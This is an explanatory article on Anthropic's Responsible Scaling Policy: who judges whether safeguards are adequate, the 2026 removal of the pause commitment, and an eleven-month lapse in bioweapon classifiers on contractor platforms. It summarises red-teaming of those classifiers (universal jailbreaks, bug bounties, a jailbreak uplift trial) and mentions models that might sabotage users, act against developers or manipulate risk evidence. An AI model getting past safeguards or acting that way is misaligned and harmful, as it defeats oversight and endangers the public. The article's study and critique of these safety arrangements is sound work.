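# Anthropic as judge of its own safeguards, and whether that makes a pause unlikely

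## Anthropic's scaling policy and what it says about halting

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company known for its Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a public share sale, lists co-founder Dario Amodei as chief executive.

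Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from its own models, in September 2023. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human existence. The RSP was the first such policy published by any company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

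For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's scaling policy was best known for what the company called "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Both versions of the policy involve the same few people. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the final decisions together. The RSO is an Anthropic employee who carries out the policy and interprets any unclear wording. The Board of Directors approves changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are separate from management, advises on those changes and receives the risk assessments.

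### Thresholds, safeguards and safety levels

The original policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for stricter protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, set a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To judge this, Anthropic considered an attacker with funding, up to a year of time and no special expertise, and compared what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve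 with the online resources of 2023.

Below that threshold the ASL-2 standard was enough. It included a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. Above the threshold Anthropic needed ASL-3. Its deployment requirements covered misuse by customers. Anthropic had to show, by having testers attack the system, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. The security requirements covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it without any of Anthropic's controls. Anthropic had to be well protected against criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against a state programme that singled it out.

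If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

### The first design: safeguards or a stop

Version 2.2 did not call for an immediate halt if a model needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic could not supply straight away. The chief executive and the RSO could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker or simpler to put in place. For example, Anthropic might block certain answers, send questions in a sensitive field to a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure would do, the company would withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold. If the shortfall was in security, it would delete the weights. Anthropic said these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", given the interim options.

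The rule on pausing training was separate, and narrower than the policy's reputation suggests. As long as Anthropic lacked ASL-3 security for one model, it would not train another of equal or greater ability. Staff would track the new model's abilities during pretraining, the long first phase of training. If the new model matched the earlier one, they would pause until they had met the security standard and established that it was sufficient. In a footnote, Anthropic stated that meeting the security standard was enough to continue training, whether or not it had met the deployment standard. Weak defences against misuse could therefore prevent a model's release, but could not by themselves pause the training of its successor.

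Anthropic treated a pause as something that might happen. It committed to running exercises for incidents that included pausing training, and to preparing its staff for the possibility.

The promise also had limits that many readers missed. One was that Anthropic had detailed the safeguards only up to ASL-3. It expected to require ASL-4 at a higher weapons threshold, where a model could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, but it had not yet said what ASL-4 would contain. It promised to specify this before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold.

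Another limit was an escape clause about competitors, again in a footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund trace the clause to a much narrower one in the 2023 policy, which applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. They think the broader wording made all the commitments of the first design conditional in principle, and they fault Anthropic for letting people believe otherwise.

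### The 2026 rewrite and the reason for it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company has amended it four times since. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, links version 3.4, effective since 8 July, as the current text.

Under the original design of Anthropic's scaling policy, a pause followed if Anthropic found it could not meet its safeguards. The current policy does not include this rule. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause. Williams and Freund, who quote him, note that others dispute the word "implied" and think the old commitment was firmer.

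Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which no developer can secure the result they all need by acting alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If one of them stopped to build safeguards and the rest carried on, dangerous models would arrive anyway, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it looks likely enough to prepare for.

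That is a forecast about rivals joined to a claim about Anthropic's own usefulness, and a reader can accept the first without the second. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it added three observations from its experience with the old policy:

- Thresholds had turned out to be hard to read. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in.
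- Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The strictest safeguards might be beyond any one company. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined a scale of security levels for model weights, and its report on the subject describes the top level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and instead changed the commitments openly, before it reached the higher levels. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push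 harder for regulation than it has.

The two designs compare as follows, with biological weapons as the example.

| Situation | First design (version 2.2, May 2025) | Second design (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives significant help to people with basic technical training | Anthropic must have ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic will keep ASL-3 protections or better, whatever rivals do |
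| A model gives expert-level help to well-resourced teams or states | Anthropic expects to require ASL-4, still unspecified | Anthropic will extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and recommends a higher standard to the whole industry |
| Safeguards fall short of the standard for that ability | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; a pause in training if security is the problem | Anthropic discusses the shortfall in a Risk Report and explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
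| A rival goes ahead without similar safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic has no duty to meet the industry-wide standard |

Little has changed in practice for the less advanced kind of weapons help, because the ASL-3 protections stay. The change is greater at the higher threshold, which a model now crosses if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to break its defences reliably or to cause catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's levels. Anthropic itself promises only to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of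 uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and answering the threat. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. Now it starts with a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

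The Risk Report now fills much of the role that the halt condition used to. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each type of threat, the company sets out the evidence on what its models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic then makes a risk-benefit determination, explaining "whether, and if so why" it believes that the benefits justify the risks. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the discussion of models that might act against their developers' intentions alone takes up more than sixty pages.

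Version 3.4 contains no rule for what happens if Anthropic judges a model's risks to be unjustified. Anthropic would presumably not carry on with such a model, but that is a guess, whereas the first design had a written consequence.

### What remains of the duty to stop

The policy's appendix on competitors still contains two duties to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

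The first duty applies when Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to produce one. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a long delay could end the duty by letting competitors catch up. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. That leaves the evidence about competitors as the main open condition.

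The second duty covers the opposite case, in which every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The first requires Anthropic to have clear evidence about other companies' unreleased work, but it admits in the same appendix that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment. The second is not met if even one competitor is careless. Neither duty applies if several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards.

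Anthropic addresses that situation in one sentence, which states that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases that the appendix does not cover. Readers of version 3.0 had asked for clearer language, and in April 2026 Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause where the policy did not require it and was now saying so more plainly. Such a pause would be discretionary, since no set of facts obliges the company to make it. Williams and Freund observe that it is also unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections.

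## The judgments that come before a halt, and who makes them

If Anthropic's bioweapon protections fell below the ASL-3 level it has promised to keep, someone would have to decide that they had before the question of a pause came up. Under both designs of the policy, Anthropic makes that decision and nearly all the others on which a halt depends.

### Self-judged adequacy

A company judges its own adequacy, in the sense used here, only when it writes the safety standard, gathers the evidence on whether it has met that standard, and makes the ruling. Anthropic does all three, with the work divided among several people. The chief executive and the RSO propose the wording of the policy, and the Board approves it. Staff run the tests and write up the results, and the chief executive and the RSO rule on their reports.

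Anthropic could become easier to satisfy over time when it judges whether its safeguards are adequate, and the policy's wording would not change. By contrast, when it dropped its pause rule in February 2026, it changed the standard in public and logged the change, so anyone can compare the two texts.

Anthropic can wrongly judge its safeguards adequate without breaking its policy. Staff can write the required report and the right people can sign it while the safeguards remain too weak. This differs from the several small lapses that Anthropic reported in October 2024 under the first version of the policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had left some basic prompting techniques out of its evaluations. About once a year the company commissions an outside review of its compliance, but it limits that review to procedure, "not substantive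 outcomes", so the review would not catch a mistaken judgment about whether the safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic's role as judge of its own safeguards also differs from ordinary self-reporting. A drug maker runs its own trials, and its interest may bias the evidence, but a regulator decides whether it may sell the drug. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic undertook to notify a US government body if a model needed protection above ASL-2, but the policy gave that body no decision to make.

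Anthropic can still be right when it judges its own safeguards, and its staff probably know its models better than any outsider does. But if they are wrong, no one else is responsible for issuing a correction that binds the company.

### Four rulings under version 2.2

To judge whether a new model had crossed the threshold, staff first made a quick comparison with the last model to go through full testing. The new model needed full testing only if it was "notably more capable", which Anthropic defined as either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated refinements. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

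For a model that did need full testing, staff had to map the likely ways of misusing it and produce strong evidence that it lacked the skills needed for that misuse. They also had to show that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not draw out those skills, even from versions of the model without its trained refusals, and forecast how further training would change the results. All this went into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the RSO then made the "ultimate determination" on whether the company had sufficiently established that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If they decided to deploy it, they first had to share the decision and the report with the Board and the LTBT, but they did not need either body's approval.

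If staff could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it counted as having crossed, but how much doubt was too much remained a matter of judgment. In its notes to the weapons threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific cut-off and that the comparison with the resources of 2023 was hard to make in practice. It worked from a confidential list of specific weapons-related abilities, which it planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The public could therefore read a summary of the report but could not check it against the list. Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold outside biology, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. By February 2026, it was writing that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

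**Do the safeguards meet the standard?** The document for this judgment was a Safeguards Report, one for each standard the model had to meet. The same two people made the final decision and had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. The ASL-3 criteria included attack testing, monitoring and the speed of repairs. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access or a pass mark, because a sensible pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor the system and how fast it could respond to a break.

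That reasoning is sound, since a defence that attackers break once a month but engineers repair within an hour may be safer than one that attackers break once a year and nobody repairs. But without a pass mark, two careful people can disagree about whether the same test results show that the system passed. The policy named the people who would settle such a disagreement.

Staff also had to repeat the first exercise one level up, to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. The procedure was the same, and the same people made the decision.

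The chief executive and the RSO also decided whether interim measures gave assurance equivalent to ASL-3, but Anthropic named no report for this decision. They only had to share their plan with the Board and the LTBT. They had no deadline for replacing the interim measures with the ASL-3 ones, apart from a general promise to act promptly. Among measures that met the safety criteria, they were to pick the one that changed least for customers.

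Deciding whether a substitute was equivalent was arguably the least firm of the four judgments. Anthropic would already have concluded that it lacked the required protection, and finding the substitute equivalent would let it continue. The deployment standard also had no pass mark, so there was no fixed level of protection for the substitute to match.

Before a halt, someone must judge whether lesser restrictions suffice or training must stop. Anthropic wrote only that "we" would withdraw a model, delete its weights or pause the training of its successor, without naming a decision-maker or a document. Other clauses partly fill the gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer's (RSO's) duties included approving training and deployment decisions, and the RSO or the chief executive decided what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous.

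The trigger for a training pause seems more mechanical, since it rested on the two models' effective compute, but Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Ending the pause also required a judgment that the new security was sufficient.

A model would leave the market only after successive rulings that it had crossed the threshold, that its safeguards were inadequate, and that interim measures were not an adequate substitute. The training pause needed fewer steps because, read literally, the policy let only the full security standard lift it, not interim measures. Wherever the policy named a decider, it named the same two people, so the rulings can't be assumed to be independent checks on one another.

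### One determination under version 3.4

The current procedure replaces the separate Capability and Safeguards Reports with a single Risk Report. Under section 3.4 of the policy, subject experts on Anthropic's staff assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then comment, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the drafters may revise the report in response. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment, and any deployment or development plans that follow from it, are adequate. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the Board and the LTBT.

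The wording about the two executives has hardly changed since version 2.2, but their decision has. They used to decide whether a particular model was below a particular threshold, or whether particular safeguards met a standard, and they now decide whether an assessment of the company's whole range of models is adequate. Under version 2.2, the Board and the LTBT saw the decision before the company acted on it, but under version 3.4 they see it promptly after approval, and the company does not promise to wait before acting.

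Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each model release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The approval steps in section 3.4 apply to Risk Reports, and the policy sets no equivalent steps for the separate analysis, although the RSO is still responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards the lack of a gate before deployment as the most important omission in the rewritten policy.

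Holden Karnofsky, as thezvi reports, sees an advantage in a Risk Report being unable to block anything, because its drafters are then more likely to be honest and complete. People who know that one bad sentence could delay a launch have a reason to soften it. Anthropic may well get franker reports this way, but it has given up the point at which a frank report could have stopped a launch.

The two executives' approval is enough in every case but one. If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. Version 3.4 is stricter on this point than its predecessor, which never required either body to approve a decision to deploy or train.

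But someone has to decide whether marginal risk has played a major role, and Anthropic does not say who. The RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the decision presumably falls to one of the two people whose authority the exception limits. It is hard to check from outside because it depends on how much weight marginal risk was given. Anthropic set out to cover both the absolute risk and the risk its own models add for each threat in its February 2026 Risk Report, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes with approval that the August report also covers both. The reports will therefore routinely include comparisons with rivals, and readers will have to infer whether the conclusion relies on them.

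A similar condition applies if Anthropic determines that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk. It must then add a discussion of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. "Partly" is a lower bar than "a major role". If marginal risk played some role in the justification but not a major one, the company would have to write the extra analysis, but the two executives could still approve the report by themselves.

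The exception also depends on how Anthropic rates the absolute risk. If it rates the risk as low, it doesn't need to base its case on what rivals are doing, and the Board and the LTBT have nothing to approve. An overconfident rating of "low" would therefore remove the only mandatory second opinion that might have corrected it. thezvi would prefer to drop the condition and have the Board, the LTBT, the chief executive and the RSO all approve any substantial increase in capabilities.

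### What "adequate" means

Version 3.4 does not define "adequate". The closest thing to a test is the phrase "strong argument", which recurs throughout Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic lists measures that such an argument "will likely require", but it does not make them conditions.

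Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the lower weapons threshold and for models that might sabotage their users, but does not guarantee it. For models that can automate research, it recommends a more demanding standard, with very strong proof required, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It commits to producing a strong argument only when it has a clear lead in such models.

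One objection is that whoever makes an argument is a poor judge of its strength. "They decide what is a good argument," thezvi writes, adding that a company can always build a case that convinces itself if enough depends on it. Anthropic concedes much of this. It chose arguments over fixed requirements because it could not yet specify in detail which tests or protections future models would need, and it acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

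Anthropic writes that the best way to put its recommendations into effect is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must submit arguments and "which such arguments are adequate". That could eventually mean national regulation. Until then, auditors or standards bodies might do this under voluntary schemes. Anthropic is therefore recommending an arrangement for the industry that it does not yet work under itself. One reasonable objection, which thezvi also raises, is that a government with a veto over model releases could use it as leverage for purposes unrelated to safety.

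#### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic expresses its conclusions in words. In the February report, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these phrases in the summary, so a reader cannot tell how far apart "very low" and "low" are, or how worrying "substantial" uncertainty should be. In a footnote on how it chooses which threats to study, the company says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and at other times reasons informally.

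*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and was not slowing development broadly. The change suggests that the ratings respond to evidence, but the policy doesn't require a particular action at any rating.

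The August report also shows how much judgment goes into a single rating. Anthropic based its case on misalignment on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that its staff have not noticed is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, namely that two sources of evidence make such misalignment "unlikely" and two others make it "somewhat unlikely". How well these four weaker claims support the stronger one depends on how independent they are, and a reader who thinks the four sources of evidence could all miss the same problem will estimate a higher risk than Anthropic did.

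#### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic makes the risk-benefit determination after the ratings. In February, the determination was one short paragraph. Anthropic said it believed that the risks were low, with a caveat about the effects of speeding up AI development, and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to do useful things. A longer passage said that, as a leading developer, Anthropic could steer AI towards beneficial uses, make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and inform governments and the public. Its examples included discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofits, its published methods for testing models, and its support for California's AI safety law SB 53.

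All these benefits come from Anthropic's being at the frontier rather than from any particular model, so the company could use the same list to justify each new model for as long as it rated the risks low. Anthropic expected the discussion of benefits to matter more if risks rose, and wrote that it did not want to preserve its position "at all costs". It did not say what level of risk would outweigh the benefits.

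#### Whether an outsider could prove a failure

A safety standard can be a number, a checklist or an argument, and Anthropic has used all three. They differ in how easily an outsider could show that Anthropic had failed to meet the standard.

Numerical limits are the easiest to check, because nobody needs expertise to see that tests due within three months came three days late. But that lapse also shows that a rule can be easy to check and have little to do with danger. Anthropic judged that the delay had posed minimal risk and had given staff time to improve the tests, which is believable. It then lengthened the interval to six months and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

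A number also helps only if outsiders can measure what it limits. Anthropic uses arithmetic to explain the doubling of AI progress in its research threshold. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). To apply this, the company has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. It may also count progress that it expects but has not observed, as in the November 2026 finding that Zinner reported. Even well-informed assessors can read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

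An outsider needs access, but not much judgment, to check a company against a list of required controls. For ASL-3, for example, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, and an auditor allowed inside could find out whether that control existed. But a company can have every control on the list and still be open to an attack that none of them covers. Anthropic used lists of required controls in earlier editions of the policy and has dropped them for future levels of capability, calling them "overly rigid".

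Anthropic said in October 2024 that it was replacing preset tests with a reasoned case partly because preset tests might overlook new risks or raise the alarm far too early, and because the best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. A reasoned case can adapt to new risks, but whether it fails is a matter of opinion. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported the rating of "very low", partly because of problems with its analytical rigour. That is a serious criticism, and an outsider could hardly have made it of a bare number. It did not establish that the risk was higher than Anthropic said, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. Nor did it establish that Anthropic had failed its own standard, because under the policy the chief executive and the RSO decide what is adequate.

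### One invented model, two procedures

A hypothetical new model, Larch, does well on Anthropic's quick biology tests, but a slower laboratory trial has not finished. Anthropic screens Larch's conversations with a classifier, a separate AI system that blocks weapons-related content, but hired testers have got past it twice in a month. An audit has found gaps in the security around the model's weights. A stronger successor is already in pretraining.

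| Step | Who decides, and on what basis | Could Larch or its successor stop here? |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 2.2:** quick comparison with the last fully tested model | Staff, from effective compute or elapsed time; the RSO can order full tests anyway | No. A low result would let Larch skip the remaining tests |
| Weapons threshold | Chief executive and RSO, from the Capability Report | Not yet. If they cannot rule the danger out, Larch needs ASL-3 |
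| ASL-3 safeguards | Chief executive and RSO, from the Safeguards Reports | **Yes.** Release waits if they find the classifier or the security inadequate |
| Need for ASL-4 | Chief executive and RSO, from a follow-up assessment | **Yes.** Release waits if they cannot rule the need out |
| Interim measures, such as blocking all virology questions | Chief executive and RSO, from a plan they share with the Board and LTBT | **Yes.** Larch stays off the market if they find the block is not equivalent |
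| Training of the successor | No named decider; the RSO approves training decisions | **Yes.** Training pauses if the successor matches Larch while security falls short |
| **Version 3.4:** release between Risk Reports | The RSO approves relevant deployment decisions; Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it finds Larch significantly more capable | **Yes,** if the RSO withholds approval, for which the policy sets no test |
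| Next Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO, from the draft and colleagues' comments | **Yes,** if they find the plans inadequate, though no rule states what follows |
| Case that leans heavily on rivals' models | Board and LTBT, once Anthropic accepts that the condition holds | **Yes,** if either refuses approval |
| Duties tied to competitors | No named decider | **Yes,** but only if Larch could automate research and the facts about rivals fit |
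| Any other time | Anthropic, at its discretion | **Yes,** by choice |

The facts about Larch do not settle the outcome under either version, because readers of the Safeguards Report could judge the two breaks in the classifier differently. A lenient reader would say that two in a month is rare and that engineers fixed both quickly, while a strict reader would say that a patient attacker needs only one. Under version 2.2, Larch would go on sale under the lenient reading and be held back under the strict one, and both readers could claim to have applied the text correctly. Under version 3.4, they would disagree about whether the classifier is still as robust as the company's original one and whether the remaining risk is "low".

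The versions differ more in what happens if nobody decides. Under version 2.2, Larch could not be released without a favourable ruling, so it would have stayed off the market. Under version 3.4, the RSO could approve the release based on a separate analysis, and Larch might then be on sale for months before the chief executive and the RSO ruled on the Risk Report that covered it.

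## Bioweapon safeguards declared adequate in 2025 and the gap found in 2026

Anthropic first had to judge its own ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and it judged them adequate. For the next eleven months, its main safeguard, a set of classifiers that block weapons-related answers, did not run on the platforms where tens of thousands of outside contractors talked to its models. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and corrected a risk rating it had published in February.

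### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic called the activation of ASL-3 precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon. It had only failed to rule this out, which was enough under version 2.2 of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this situation in a footnote, as a possibly long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company cannot exclude the danger. Activating ASL-3 as a precaution meant treating the model as if it had the dangerous capability, and Anthropic still had to apply the full safeguards.

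The deployment half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. It had seven criteria:

- a compelling case that staff had mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model
- several layers of defence, each meant to catch what the others let through
- red-teaming, in which people attack the system on purpose, to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently
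- repairs fast enough that a successful attack would not meaningfully help anyone cause a catastrophe
- monitoring, with a statement in advance of what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable
- for trusted users who got a version with fewer safeguards, other controls that gave equivalent assurance, such as vetting, secure access and logs
- documents showing how models met all these criteria when they ran in a partner company's systems

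The security half concerned theft of the weights. Anthropic had to model the threats, base its controls on recognised industry frameworks, plan audits that included independent expert attackers, and again document what happened in partners' systems. It expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on this. The standard did not cover state programmes that singled out Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. After a rule change that month, it also excluded insiders who already had access to the weights or could request it.

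The chief executive and the RSO had the final say on both halves. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report on the deployment safeguards, but it doesn't name either of them as having approved it. Outsiders can therefore read most of the case the two were given, but can't see how they weighed it.

### The evidence of May 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) begins by interpreting the standard the safeguards had to meet. The company acknowledged that the standard had several reasonable readings and that it could not set a numerical target, because nobody has solid statistics on how often AI would help someone build a bioweapon. It chose to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required protection on every path or perfect protection on the main ones, because it judged their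 burdens out of proportion to their benefits.

This reading is defensible, since no safeguard is perfect. But it left Anthropic to decide which paths were likely enough to count, in the same document where it argued that it had blocked them. The published report discusses seven variants of the threat, including stolen weights, black-market jailbreaks and customers who abuse an exemption, but it does not discuss contractors on the feedback platforms.

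Anthropic's central assumption was that a non-expert would need sustained help from a model, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a field. Its main defence was the classifiers, which checked both questions and answers in real time. It also used slower classifiers to search for jailbreaks afterwards, manually vetted customers who needed an exemption, and had contractors watch forums and black markets.

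The largest test was a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. The four each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and averaged 50. In an earlier study with 405 invited attackers and more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions.

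These tests used earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless questions, and the company warned that they might be less robust than the results implied. It also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers scored lower than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, though Anthropic noted that attackers stopped improving an answer as soon as it passed.

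Tests of the release candidate were mostly automated. Staff turned 25 harmful biology questions into about 10,000 examples by disguising them with known jailbreak methods, and the system blocked 99.7 per cent. An earlier bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report weaknesses, had produced a collection of successful attacks. The system blocked 98.3 per cent of these, compared with 93.1 per cent for a previous system. The current bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. That bounty and other red-teaming found a few potentially effective ones, and Anthropic said it had a remedy for each.

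A small trial tested one jailbreak with 24 people who had scientific training but no experience of biology. They spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied the jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could detect only large differences, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that every jailbreak degrades a model's answers this much.

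From this, Anthropic estimated that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In a footnote, the company said it would treat any period when the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions as similar to one with a universal jailbreak in circulation, "although worse". It expected such periods to be rare.

The case was candid and fairly strong on how hard it is to defeat the classifiers where they are running. Anthropic addressed whether they were running everywhere with promises about what it would do. It would keep an inventory of its models across "surfaces", the products and systems through which people reach a model, and would test whether the safeguards worked consistently across them. The RSO would review the safeguards before Anthropic put a model on a new surface. If the company learned of a change that could materially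 weaken its case, the RSO would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

When Anthropic announced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it listed ASL-3 among the old policy's successes and wrote that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible". By then, the classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms for about nine months.

### Eleven months without classifiers

On human feedback platforms, paid workers converse with a model and rate its answers to produce training data. Most of Anthropic's workers on these platforms come from outside vendors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the August Risk Report, the blocking classifiers ran on none of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around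 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. No reviewer received an alert, and finding the suspect conversations later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

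Anthropic allows some customers to use its models without the classifiers, but it vets them by hand, checking the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. It left the vetting on the feedback platforms to the vendors. Anthropic wrote in August that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired at one of the vendors.

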